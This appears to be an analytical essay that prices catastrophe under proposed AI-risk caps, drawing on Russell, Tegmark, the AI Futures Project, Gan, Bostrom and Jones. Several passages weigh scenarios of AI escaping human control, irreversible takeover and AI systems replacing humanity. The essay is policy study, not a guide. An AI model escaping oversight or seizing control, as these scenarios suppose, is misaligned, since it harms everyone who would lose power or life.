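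The VSL probably understates the loss when hundreds of millions die. The survivors would lose doctors, farmers and engineers, and perhaps their supply of food and medicine, and the VSL of the dead includes none of this harm. Shulman and Thornley suggest a higher VSL for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, since official guidance has sometimes recommended one for cancer, reasoning that it is a worse way to die than an accident. The OECD advises against adjusting for the type of risk because a cancer premium is hard to apply in practice. Even doubling the VSL would affect the valuation less than the choice between American and world incomes.

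Another argument relies on risk aversion. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* considers the chance that a particle collider would destroy the world. A 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people means 120 deaths on average. The paper argues that this gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, since rational people are normally risk averse. Any risk aversion would make the gamble worse than those certain deaths.

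But risk aversion about money has an explanation that doesn't apply to deaths. An extra dollar matters less to someone who already has many, while the last person to die in a catastrophe loses as much as the first. Giving extra weight to deaths that happen together can also lead to more expected deaths. Suppose the harm from N deaths in a single event is N^1.2 instead of N. Each of 820 million deaths would then count about 60 times as much as a death on its own. A government using that formula would accept about 50 million separate deaths to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of this catastrophe, even though the expected toll from that chance is 820,000 deaths. Harm to survivors is a stronger reason to treat mass death as worse than the same number of separate deaths, and analysts can estimate that harm separately.

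If humanity recovers from a mass death, most future generations will still exist, so counting them adds far more to the cost of extinction than to the cost of mass death. The mass death totals below cover only the people killed. The extinction rows show how much the total depends on whose lives are counted.

| Loss | At the American VSL ($10 million) | At the world-income VSL ($1.6 million) |
|---|---|---|
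| A tenth of humanity dies | $8.2 quadrillion | $1.3 quadrillion |
| Five billion people die | $50 quadrillion | $8 quadrillion |
| Extinction, counting only people now alive | $82 quadrillion | $13 quadrillion |
| Extinction, adding one future generation as Jones does | $246 quadrillion | $39 quadrillion |
| Extinction, adding a trillion future people without discounting | about $10,000 quadrillion | about $1,600 quadrillion |

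## Caps proposed for AI and the prices they imply

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, derives a strict cap on AI risk from nuclear power. In Damian Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, an interview for The Times in December 2025, he took 1 in 10 million as an acceptable yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown. He said the acceptable chance of human extinction must then be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which rates AI companies on safety, he asked for proof that the companies could cut the annual risk of losing control of AI to 1 in 100 million. The two caps cover different events, since people could survive a loss of control, and only the second is explicitly annual.

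The nuclear figure also varies. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, reports the argument with an accepted meltdown risk of 1 in a million a year, rather than 1 in 10 million, but the same extinction limit of 1 in 100 million. The extinction limit is therefore only 100 times stricter than the meltdown limit in Koch's version, and only 10 times stricter in the other. Russell's argument doesn't account for how much worse extinction would be than a meltdown, or for how the benefits of AI compare with those of a reactor. If a meltdown cost $500 billion (an invented figure), extinction at $82 quadrillion would be 164,000 times worse, and tightening the 1 in 10 million limit in proportion would give about 1 in 1.6 trillion. But AI could bring far larger benefits than a reactor, which would justify a looser limit.

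A nuclear limit may also cost much less to meet, since engineers may be able to bring a reactor's risk below it just by buying better equipment. If nobody knows how to bring an AI system's risk down to 1 in 100 million, a similar limit would block the system entirely, and the cost would be the value of everything it would have produced.

Russell has not always given a number. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he asked that developers demonstrate safety before release, as makers of reactors, aircraft and medicines must. In an interview with the German newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he said the acceptable risk of extinction would probably be zero. As on the square-root curve, no finite price corresponds to a cap of zero if useful systems can carry arbitrarily small risks.

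Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, looks instead to the first atomic bomb test, in 1945. Scientists considered beforehand whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), the physicist Arthur Compton later said that he had approved the test after calculating the odds as slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the probability that superintelligence escapes human control, which he puts at 90 percent. He is asking for a calculation rather than proposing a cap, but Compton's figure suggests a cap of 1 in 3 million. It would apply once, to the decision to build the system, and would cover all the risk that follows.

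### One percent per company per month

*How to pace the US frontier*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in August 2026, proposes a much looser cap. Each leading company would have to keep the existential risk it poses below 1 percent a month. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk, and the regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates.

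The group starts from AI that can fully automate coding. It supposes that companies going at full speed would need 18 months to get from there to AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, with a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover during that time. Regulation might lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent chance is a cumulative hazard of 0.51, or 0.95 percent per company per month when divided among three companies over 18 months. If regulation stretched the period to 30 months, each company would have to stay at 0.57 percent a month to keep the same total. Three companies that each used a full 1 percent a month for 30 months would together run a 59 percent risk.

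The figure is therefore an estimate of what American regulation could achieve alone, and the group doesn't present it as an acceptable level of risk. It calls the threshold "enormously high" and contrasts it with the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. An aircraft flying nonstop for a month at that limit would run a risk of about 1 in 1.4 million. Three companies each running a 1 percent risk a month would together run a 30 percent risk over a year, which is 30 million times Russell's annual limit for loss of control.

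None of these caps is law, and a regulator who wanted to enforce one would need estimates that may not exist. The AI Futures Project notes that a recent risk report on AI companies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, contains no quantitative estimates. Euronews (2025) reported that independent analysts had found no company with a testable plan for keeping control of highly capable AI. A regulator would also have to decide when a takeover has happened. The AI Futures Project considers an early sign, that a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, and a late one, that a billion people have died. By then, governments might have lost the power to intervene long before.

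### The price of refusing $12 trillion

Suppose a cap forbids an AI system whose risk of catastrophe is just above the limit. Assume for illustration that the system would bring $12 trillion of benefits, about a tenth of the world's yearly output. Refusing it implies a price for catastrophe of at least the benefit divided by the risk. The table also includes a refusal at a 10 percent risk. A quintillion is 1,000 quadrillion, and a sextillion is a million quadrillion.

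| Risk of the refused system | Lowest implied price of catastrophe | Per person now alive | Compared with $82 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $120 trillion | $15,000 | 0.15 percent |
| 1 percent | $1.2 quadrillion | $146,000 | 1.5 percent |
| 1 in 3 million | $36 quintillion | $4.4 billion | 440 times |
| 1 in 100 million | $1.2 sextillion | $146 billion | 15,000 times |
| 1 in a billion | $12 sextillion | $1.5 trillion | 150,000 times |

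The $82 quadrillion is the value of everyone now alive at $10 million per life. Someone who put the loss from extinction at that amount would accept an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 6,800 for a gain of $12 trillion. They would find Russell's and Compton's limits much too strict for this system and the 1 percent limit much too loose. For example, the 1 percent limit would permit a system with a 0.5 percent risk of extinction, which is an expected loss of $410 trillion for a gain of $12 trillion.

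Counting future people closes some of the gap. A trillion future people are valued at $10,000 quadrillion, and the price implied by Compton's figure is only 3.6 times that. Matching the price implied by a cap of 1 in 100 million would require counting about 120 trillion future people.

Russell's limit is annual, so the $12 trillion must be one year's benefits. If the system would take ten years to produce that amount, the annual benefit is $1.2 trillion and the price falls to $120 quintillion, still almost 1,500 times the yardstick. Compton's figure applies to a single decision, so all the later benefits count. A system worth $12 trillion a year for ten years would raise the price implied by Compton's figure to $360 quintillion.

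The period matters most for the AI Futures Project's monthly cap. If one company's system would bring $12 trillion a year, a month's benefits are $1 trillion, and giving them up to avoid a 1 percent risk implies a price of $100 trillion. If three companies share the $12 trillion equally, the implied price is $33 trillion for each. $82 quadrillion is more than 800 times even the higher of these prices. The AI Futures Project also counts outcomes in which people survive without power, so someone who cared mainly about deaths might find $82 quadrillion too high for this cap, though probably not 800 times too high.

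### Systems far above the cap

The largest prices in the table all come from systems whose risk is close to a very strict limit. Many people in the field think the actual risk is much higher. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 percent. Whitworth's interview lists company leaders' estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm, including 10 percent from Google's Sundar Pichai and 25 percent from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Opinions in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) differ widely. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

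If the risk is 10 percent, refusing $12 trillion implies a price of at least $120 trillion, or $15,000 per person alive. Anyone who values lives at even a small fraction of the usual rate would therefore refuse too. If the benefits were $12 trillion a year for the whole decade covered by Hubinger's estimate, that minimum would rise to $1.2 quadrillion, still less than a sixtieth of $82 quadrillion.

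Russell's limit would also forbid this system, but we can infer very little from that about the price Russell puts on extinction. A cap of 1 in 100 million and an expected-value rule that prices extinction at $82 quadrillion would both reject any $12 trillion system with a risk above 1 in 6,800. They give different results only for systems with risks between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 6,800, which the cap forbids and the rule allows. Whether the cap is extreme in practice therefore depends on whether anyone can build systems in that range.

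Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Those multiples correspond to a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which would still be outside the range. A system with a 10 percent risk would exceed the 1 in 100 million limit by a factor of 10 million.

Safety research could bring a system into the range, but the last improvements might be very expensive per catastrophe avoided. Suppose $1 trillion of safety work would cut a system's risk from 10 percent to 1 in a million, and another $1 trillion would cut it to 1 in 100 million (both figures are invented). The first step costs about $10 trillion per catastrophe avoided and the second about $1 quintillion. The average for the two steps together is about $20 trillion, because nearly all the reduction comes from the first. The average cost of meeting a strict cap can therefore look reasonable even when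 the final step costs more than almost anyone would pay.

### A cap on mass death

Caps on smaller catastrophes can imply ordinary prices. Suppose a company gives up $1 billion to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will use its model to kill a million people, which is an expected toll of 100 deaths. The implied price is $10 trillion per catastrophe, or $10 million per life, about the value of a statistical life (VSL) that US agencies use.

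Part of the $10 trillion might reflect losses other than deaths. Russell told Whitworth that disasters such as cyberattacks on communications or a small engineered pandemic could kill thousands or millions of people and cost from several hundred billion dollars to trillions. If the catastrophe would also cause $1 trillion of economic damage, the company's choice implies a value of $9 million per life.

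The same limit implies a higher price per life when more money is at stake. Giving up $12 trillion to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths implies $120 billion per life. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the implied price is $120 million per life, about 12 times the usual figure.

The AI Futures Project suggests that its proposal would ideally have several thresholds, for catastrophes of different sizes up to extinction. To keep the price of a life the same at each threshold, a regulator would have to tighten the limit in proportion to the number of deaths. For a $1 billion project at $10 million per life, the limits would be 1 in 10,000 for a million deaths, 1 in 10 million for a billion deaths and 1 in 82 million for the death of everyone. The last is close to Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million, which is therefore about right for AI projects worth roughly $1 billion,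 if one counts only people now alive.

### A model of a monthly ceiling

The AI Futures Project doesn't estimate what its cap would cost. Gan provides a rough answer with a model in which AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, developing stronger models and doing safety research. Capability, F, runs from 0, when AI can fully automate coding, to 1, when it beats top experts. The monthly hazard of an irreversible loss of control is

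[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

Gan distinguishes between the monthly danger from use, h(F), and the danger per unit of progress, k(F). The speed of progress is v, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard, including that from later and stronger models.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from the AI Futures Project's example. The hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20 a month, and three quarters of the total falls in the last three months. A rival needs about a year to catch up, so Gan allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late.

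Gan sets the ceiling so that companies slowing down just enough to obey it would use up exactly the 12 months. That gives 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Like the AI Futures Project's 1 percent, the ceiling reflects a judgement about how long the leader can wait, and Gan never puts a value on the catastrophe.

Nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan fits a central estimate of this productivity by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. At the fitted productivity, a month of safety research with the usual 5 percent of computing power removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Before any safety research, the danger from using the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the companies must halve it nearly six times. With all their computing power on safety, each halving takes 2.9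 months, and the whole reduction takes about 17. The deadline leaves 30 months, which is enough unless productivity is below 0.57 times the fitted value, in which case no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

One policy that can meet both limits puts all computing power into safety research for the first year. The companies then follow the original development path a year late. Because computing power quadruples in a year, they need only an eighth of it for development, instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The policy meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted figure, and at that minimum the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and the policy costs 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years.

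### The price of Gan's ceiling

Gan reports the lost services and the risk side by side and does not convert one into the other. Let V be the five-year value of AI services at full speed. Giving up 13 percent of V to lower the risk from 75 to 8 percent, a reduction of 67 percentage points, costs

0.13V / 0.67 ≈ 0.19V

per catastrophe averted, or about a fifth of the five-year service value. If V were $12 trillion, the price would be about $2.3 trillion, or $280 per person alive.

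The two risk figures assume different productivities for safety research, but the mismatch makes only a small difference to the price. The 75 percent figure uses the fitted productivity, while the 8 percent figure uses 0.69 times that value. Less productive safety research also makes full-speed development more dangerous. At the lower productivity, Gan's equations give a full-speed risk of about 88 percent, so the policy reduces the risk by 80 percentage points and the price is 0.16V. At the fitted productivity, the policy lowers the risk from 75 to 2 percent, for a price of 0.18V. The lost services are the same in both cases because the policy fixes the use of computing power in advance.

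These prices are all averages over the whole reduction in risk, and the marginal price is very different. Four policies at the fitted productivity illustrate the difference. The second meets a much looser ceiling of 0.50 a month, which Gan uses to check the model, and its 44 percent risk follows from Gan's equations. The third is the cheapest policy of this type that keeps the 0.0492 ceiling if regulators can rule out any productivity below the fitted value. Under it, safety research runs for 7.5 months before development resumes.

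| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost | Price of the step from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75 percent | none | – |
| Ceiling of 0.50 a month | 44 percent | 1.0 percent | 0.03V |
| Ceiling of 0.0492 a month, cheapest policy | 8 percent | 4.1 percent | 0.09V |
| Ceiling of 0.0492 a month, full year of safety research first | 2 percent | 13 percent | 1.5V |

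Moving from the third policy to the fourth costs about one and a half times the five-year value of AI services per catastrophe averted, which is eight times the fourth policy's average cost. The ceiling doesn't require this step if the productivity of safety research matches Gan's central figure, because the third policy already complies. Regulators who took the step would be paying for protection in case research turned out to be less productive. Someone who priced a catastrophe anywhere between 0.09V and 1.5V would choose the third of these four policies.

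Even the highest of these prices is small compared with the value of everyone alive. If V were $12 trillion, 1.5V would be $18 trillion, or about $2,200 per person. Someone who valued a catastrophe at $82 quadrillion would readily take the last step and look for further reductions in risk.

The prices may still be too high, because Gan counts AI services as if a catastrophe would not interrupt them. If losing control ended the services, customers would receive less than a third of V on average at full speed, because less than a tenth of the services arrive in the first two years and there is a 75 percent chance that a catastrophe stops nearly all the rest. The full year of safety research gives up 13 percent of V but leaves a 98 percent chance of receiving what remains, or about 85 percent of V on average. Even someone who valued only AI services and not human lives would then choose the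 safer policy.

A lower estimate of the risk raises the price. When Gan reruns the scenario with a full-speed risk of 10 percent, the matching ceiling falls to 0.0037 a month, and the same policy still meets it. The policy still costs 13 percent of services but can remove at most 10 percentage points of risk, so the average price rises to about 1.3V. A slower transition also raises the price. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, customers wait 48 months for any service. The full year of safety research then costs 43 percent of V, and the average price at the fitted productivity is 0.58V.

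The reduction in risk also depends on how companies obey the ceiling. If they keep developing and slow down only when the hazard reaches the limit, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 64.5 percent, a much smaller reduction than under either policy that starts with safety research. The ceiling by itself does not guarantee any reduction, because a hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77 percent risk, slightly more than at full speed.

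A cap can raise total risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a companion model with a foreign rival that starts six months behind and gets about four fifths of its early progress by learning from the leader. A monthly ceiling on the leader alone lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the chance for the world, because it slows the leader late in development and gives the rival time to catch up with very capable and dangerous systems of its own. The leader's government can still calculate a price by dividing the value of the forgone services by the reduction in domestic risk. The same calculation for the world gives a negative number, which can't be interpreted as the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

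## How the implied price changes when the forgone benefits are very large

Advanced AI might bring benefits worth far more than the $12 trillion used to price the proposed caps, for example by curing ageing or making everyone many times richer. Dividing such large benefits by a small risk gives a very high price for catastrophe, and the price has no upper limit if the benefits have none. The price also depends on the unit of measurement and on whether the cap prevents the benefits permanently or only delays them.

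### The general formula

Let s be the value of life without advanced AI, S its value if AI goes well, and −K the value of a catastrophe. Launching the AI leads to S with probability 1 − p and to −K with probability p. Someone who refuses to launch must therefore believe that

s ≥ (1 − p)S − pK.

Solving for K gives

K ≥ ((1 − p)S − s)/p.

For small risks this is close to the break-even price B/p for an all-or-nothing project. The benefit B is S − s, and the full loss from a catastrophe is s + K, since people also lose the life they already have. The condition can then be written as s + K ≥ (1 − p)(S − s)/p, with the factor 1 − p included because the benefit arrives only if no catastrophe happens.

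When S is much larger than s, doubling S roughly doubles the smallest K that justifies refusing, so K can grow without limit. But K divided by S never needs to exceed (1 − p)/p. Someone who refuses a 1 percent risk therefore never has to think catastrophe is more than 99 times as bad as success is good, however good success would be. At a risk of 1 in a million, the limit is about a million times.

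### Longer lives

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, measures the benefits in years of life. Superintelligence might cure ageing, so Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. Without it, the average person now alive has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, and could expect to live another 1,400 years. If the launch would kill everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

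(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below about 97 percent.

K is zero in this model, because extinction costs people their remaining years and nothing else. Anyone who refuses to launch at a much lower risk must think extinction is worse than that. At a 1 percent risk,

K ≥ (0.99 × 1,400 − 40)/0.01 = 134,600

life-years for each person alive. At a risk of 1 in a million, K is at least 1.36 billion life-years per person. Other life expectancies show how K keeps growing while its ratio to S levels off:

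| Life expectancy if AI goes well | Smallest K for refusing a 1 percent risk, in life-years per person | K divided by S |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 1,940 | 32 |
| 1,400 years | 134,600 | 96 |
| 14,000 years | 1.38 million | 98.7 |
| 1 million years | 99 million | 99.0 |

No individual has 134,600 years to lose, but K can include other people's lives. Suppose humanity will have future generations if it refuses AI or if AI goes well, and none if it goes extinct. Let their lives add up to F life-years for each person now alive. Refusing is then the better choice if

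s + F ≥ (1 − p)(S + F),

and solving for F gives the same formula as for K. A K of 134,600 therefore corresponds to about 15 trillion future lives of 73 years, the current life expectancy at birth. Refusing a risk of 1 in a million would take about 150 quadrillion such lives.

K is also much smaller for people who care less about distant years. At Bostrom's middle discount rate of 3 percent a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth 32.6 years today, and an expected 40 years are worth 18.2. The break-even risk for a now-or-never launch falls from 97 to 44 percent, and refusing a 1 percent risk implies a K of only about 1,400 discounted life-years. Longer lives could hardly raise K, since even immortality would be worth only 33.3 years today.

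Even without discounting, people may value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. Bostrom notes that few would toss a coin between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. With the diminishing returns he takes from health economics, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk is 93 percent. That risk would be much lower for someone who thought that life beyond about 70 adds almost nothing. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that extra years have little appeal today mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

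Bostrom says these models don't by themselves support any particular policy. They count only people alive today, and no one controls the timing of AI as completely as the models assume. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that Bostrom can't easily disown the conclusions, because he chose to publish this analysis before one that counts future people. He also thinks Bostrom's models leave out what people want. He believes most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is right, most people's K is above about 90,000 life-years. He would also require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. No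 value of K can represent that condition, because it concerns who may take the risk.

Another objection starts from a footnote in Bostrom's paper, where he says that p could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people would then be acceptable under the model, provided the other 3 percent could each expect to live another 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about future generations should prefer it to a 97 percent chance of extinction, since the survivors could have children. Someone could still object more to the certain deaths because sacrificing most people for the rest is unfair. But that is a reason to doubt a rule based only on average life expectancy, and it doesn't make a 97 percent risk of extinction any easier to accept.

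### More consumption

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from a different benefit, faster economic growth. In the first of two models, AI raises consumption by g = 10 percent a year and carries a δ = 1 percent chance of extinction for each year it runs. Society chooses how many years, T, to run it, and Jones simplifies by supposing that all the growth and all the risk come at once. Survivors then consume c = c₀e^(gT) for ever, where c₀ is today's consumption, and the probability of surviving is e^(−δT). The best T maximises

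e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is the utility of a year at a given level of consumption and death has a utility of zero.

Running the AI slightly longer raises consumption at rate g but puts everyone's life at risk at rate δ. It is worth continuing until

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because a life worth $10 million with 40 years left comes to $250,000 a year, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year. Since g/δ is 10, society should run the AI until growth has made people rich enough to value a year of life at 10 years of consumption.

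How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, while at higher values each doubling adds less than the one before.

| γ | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Years of running the AI | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33 percent |
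| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2 percent |

In a 2025 talk, Jones explained the drop by saying that people whose living standards are already high need more years to enjoy them, not a fourth flat-screen TV.

The case of γ = 2 shows what happens to the price when the benefits in money are infinite. With today's consumption set to 1, Jones's figures give

u(c) = 7 − 1/c.

Utility is 6 today, and it approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit. Infinite wealth is therefore only a sixth better than an ordinary American life. Putting s = 6 and S = 7 into the general formula, refusing infinite consumption at a 1 percent risk requires

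K ≥ (0.99 × 7 − 6)/0.01 = 93.

Adding the 6 that people lose by dying gives a total loss of 99, or 16.5 times the value of a life today. If a life is normally worth $10 million, the refusal implies a price of $165 million per life. Dividing infinite dollars by the same 1 percent would have given an infinite price. But a finite price can still be extreme, since refusing at a risk of 1 in a million would imply $1.7 trillion per life.

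Someone with K = 0 would accept up to a 1 in 7 chance of extinction (about 14 percent) to jump from today's consumption to infinite consumption. In Jones's second model, the limit falls to 7.1 percent because consumption grows at 2 percent a year even without AI, which would supply half of the gain anyway. This model has a single risk at launch, and society either adopts AI permanently or never does. For γ = 3, the highest acceptable risk is 2.6 percent. With γ = 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, which Jones finds unappealing.

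Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find the same divide. With bounded utility, which they prefer because most estimates of individual risk aversion support it, their planner would pay a great deal for safety and might give up transformative AI if the risk couldn't be removed. Only unbounded utility overturns this result. They warn that the curvature of the utility function is estimated from studies of how individuals spread their spending over time, and nobody knows whether it also describes how humanity should take risks with its survival. They add that the political leaders or chief executives who make the decision may be much less averse to risk than most people.

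The limit on utility from consumption does not apply to the benefit of longer lives. In Jones's second model, AI might halve the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, the highest acceptable risk then rises from 4.9 to 29 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Most of the increase comes from the extra years. Jones discounts the future at 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so halving mortality lowers the combined rate from 2 to 1.5 percent. That makes a constant stream of wellbeing a third more valuable, which would justify a 25 percent risk even if AI brought no extra growth.

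Giving future people more weight through a lower discount rate can raise or lower the acceptable risk, so it doesn't always favour a strict cap. When Jones discounts the future much less and AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the highest acceptable risk at γ = 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the highest acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too.

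Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. He notes that many people disagree and that their view could lower all these thresholds.

### When growth and risk arrive together

Jones's first model has a surprising consequence for probability caps. Suppose a regulator caps the total chance of extinction at ε. Running the AI for T years gives a risk of 1 − e^(−δT), so the cap allows

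T = −ln(1 − ε)/δ,

or roughly ε/δ years. With a 1 percent risk for each year of use, a 1 percent cap permits about one year and a cap of 1 in a million permits about 53 minutes.

On the square-root curve, making a cap 10,000 times stricter made the implied price of catastrophe 100 times higher. In Jones's model the price hardly changes. Whether the AI has already run for a year or for 53 minutes, running it a little longer adds growth at rate g and risk at rate δ. An expected-value rule therefore stops at the cap only if a year of life is worth

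g/δ = 10

years of consumption at that point. The cap ε doesn't appear in this formula, so every binding cap implies the same figure, however tight it is. At today's consumption, raising the value of a life-year from 6 to 10 years of consumption raises the VSL from $10 million to about $17 million. That is not much above the $14.2 million that DOT uses, and it is well within the range of the estimates behind EPA's figure.

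The implied value depends on how dangerous the growth is:

| Risk for each year of use, at 10 percent growth | Implied value of a life-year, in years of consumption | Implied VSL at today's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | no binding cap | – |
| 1 percent | 10 | $17 million |
| 0.1 percent | 100 | $167 million |
| 0.01 percent | 1,000 | $1.7 billion |

At a 2 percent risk, g/δ is 5. An American who values a life-year at 6 years of consumption would never switch the AI on, so no cap changes the decision. Poorer people might choose differently. With γ = 1, someone who consumes 16 percent as much as the average American values a life-year at about 4.2 years of consumption and would run the same system for a while.

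At the other end of the table, the cap stops people from using a technology that would double their consumption in seven years at a total risk of less than 0.1 percent. Faster growth raises the implied price, as lower risk does. Growiec and Prettner think output could eventually grow as fast as computing hardware, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. At 30 percent growth and a 1 percent risk, a binding cap would imply a VSL of $50 million.

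This result assumes only one kind of AI, whose growth and risk always come in the same proportion. If developers could choose among systems, they would first use the ones with the most growth per unit of risk. A tight cap would then rule out some systems that offer a lot of growth for little risk, and its implied price would rise, as it does on the square-root curve. So to judge whether a strict cap is extreme, an analyst needs to know what the safest useful systems could achieve.

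### Delay and permanent loss

In all these calculations except Jones's first model, refusing AI means never having it. A cap may instead delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk. People then still receive most of the benefits later, so the value of refusing is close to S, and the implied K can be very small or even negative.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the classic argument that delay loses little compared with extinction. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ at a time, and every second's delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would lose only a tiny share of all the potential lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom concludes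 that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The arithmetic is simple. If a good future would last D years, postponing it by d years loses a fraction d/D of its value. If K is zero and the present counts for little, the delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than

d/D.

If D is a billion years, a one-year delay breaks even when it reduces the risk by 1 in a billion, and a ten-year delay when it reduces the risk by 1 in 100 million, the same size as Russell's annual limit. Someone who counts future people in this way can accept the delay caused by a very strict cap without putting any special price on extinction.

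The calculation changes if only people now alive count. According to Bostrom's 2026 paper, about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. Suppose that AI would prevent all these deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives, while lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 82 million on average. The delay breaks even when the risk falls by

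62 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76 percentage points.

If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the figure would be about 0.08 points. The calculation also treats a death from old age during the delay as equal in badness to a death from extinction.

For the same delay, a smaller reduction in risk implies a higher price. Someone who accepts a year's delay to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk must consider extinction at least as bad as 620 billion separate deaths, or 76 times the number of people alive. For a risk of 1 in a million, the figure is 62 trillion deaths. Extinction can be that bad only if it destroys something besides the lives of people alive today.

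Bostrom's timing model gives a higher cost of delay. It supposes that the risk at launch falls at a steady rate r as safety research continues. With a yearly death rate of m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch under the formula is after about nine years, when the risk is 19 percent. Waiting any longer would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than it would save through better safety.

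These results assume a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year, which Bostrom chose to give a life expectancy of 40 years. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply with age. With the current rate of 0.76 percent a year, the same formula gives a best delay of about 20 years, until the risk is 6 percent. The best delay for people now alive is probably between the delays for these two death rates, because their death rate will rise as they age.

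In Bostrom's more detailed models, safety research can speed up once developers have a finished system to study. The best course in these models is often to move quickly until that point and then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could backfire, for example by driving development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, or by turning into a permanent ban.

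A pause that works can save more lives than it loses, even counting only people now alive. In Gan's example, a year of safety research before development resumes lowers the chance of losing control from 75 to 8 percent. If losing control would kill everyone, the pause saves about 5.5 billion people on average. Even if AI would otherwise have ended all ordinary deaths at once, the delay leads to only 62 million deaths. A pause of the same length that removed only a 10 percent risk would save 13 times as many lives as were lost to the delay.

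### What divides the two sides

Someone who counts only people now alive needs a risk reduction of 0.76 percentage points to justify a year's delay, while someone who counts a billion-year future needs a reduction of 1 in a billion. The thresholds differ because the two people disagree about how much, if anything, extinction destroys beyond the lives of people now alive. They can still agree about how dangerous AI is, how many people die each year and how much safety research would help.

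This also explains why Bostrom's two papers support different conclusions. The 2003 paper said that someone who cares only about existing people should value speed as well as safety, since those people might die of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper analyzes that case and leaves out future generations.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, disputes the long-term part of the loss. An asteroid that destroyed humanity might leave the universe without any descendants from Earth, but AI systems that destroyed humanity would probably survive and could settle the galaxy. The essay calls this a catastrophe of replacement. It would be terrible for the 8 billion people who died, but the long future would still happen, so the calculation would no longer include Bostrom's astronomical numbers.

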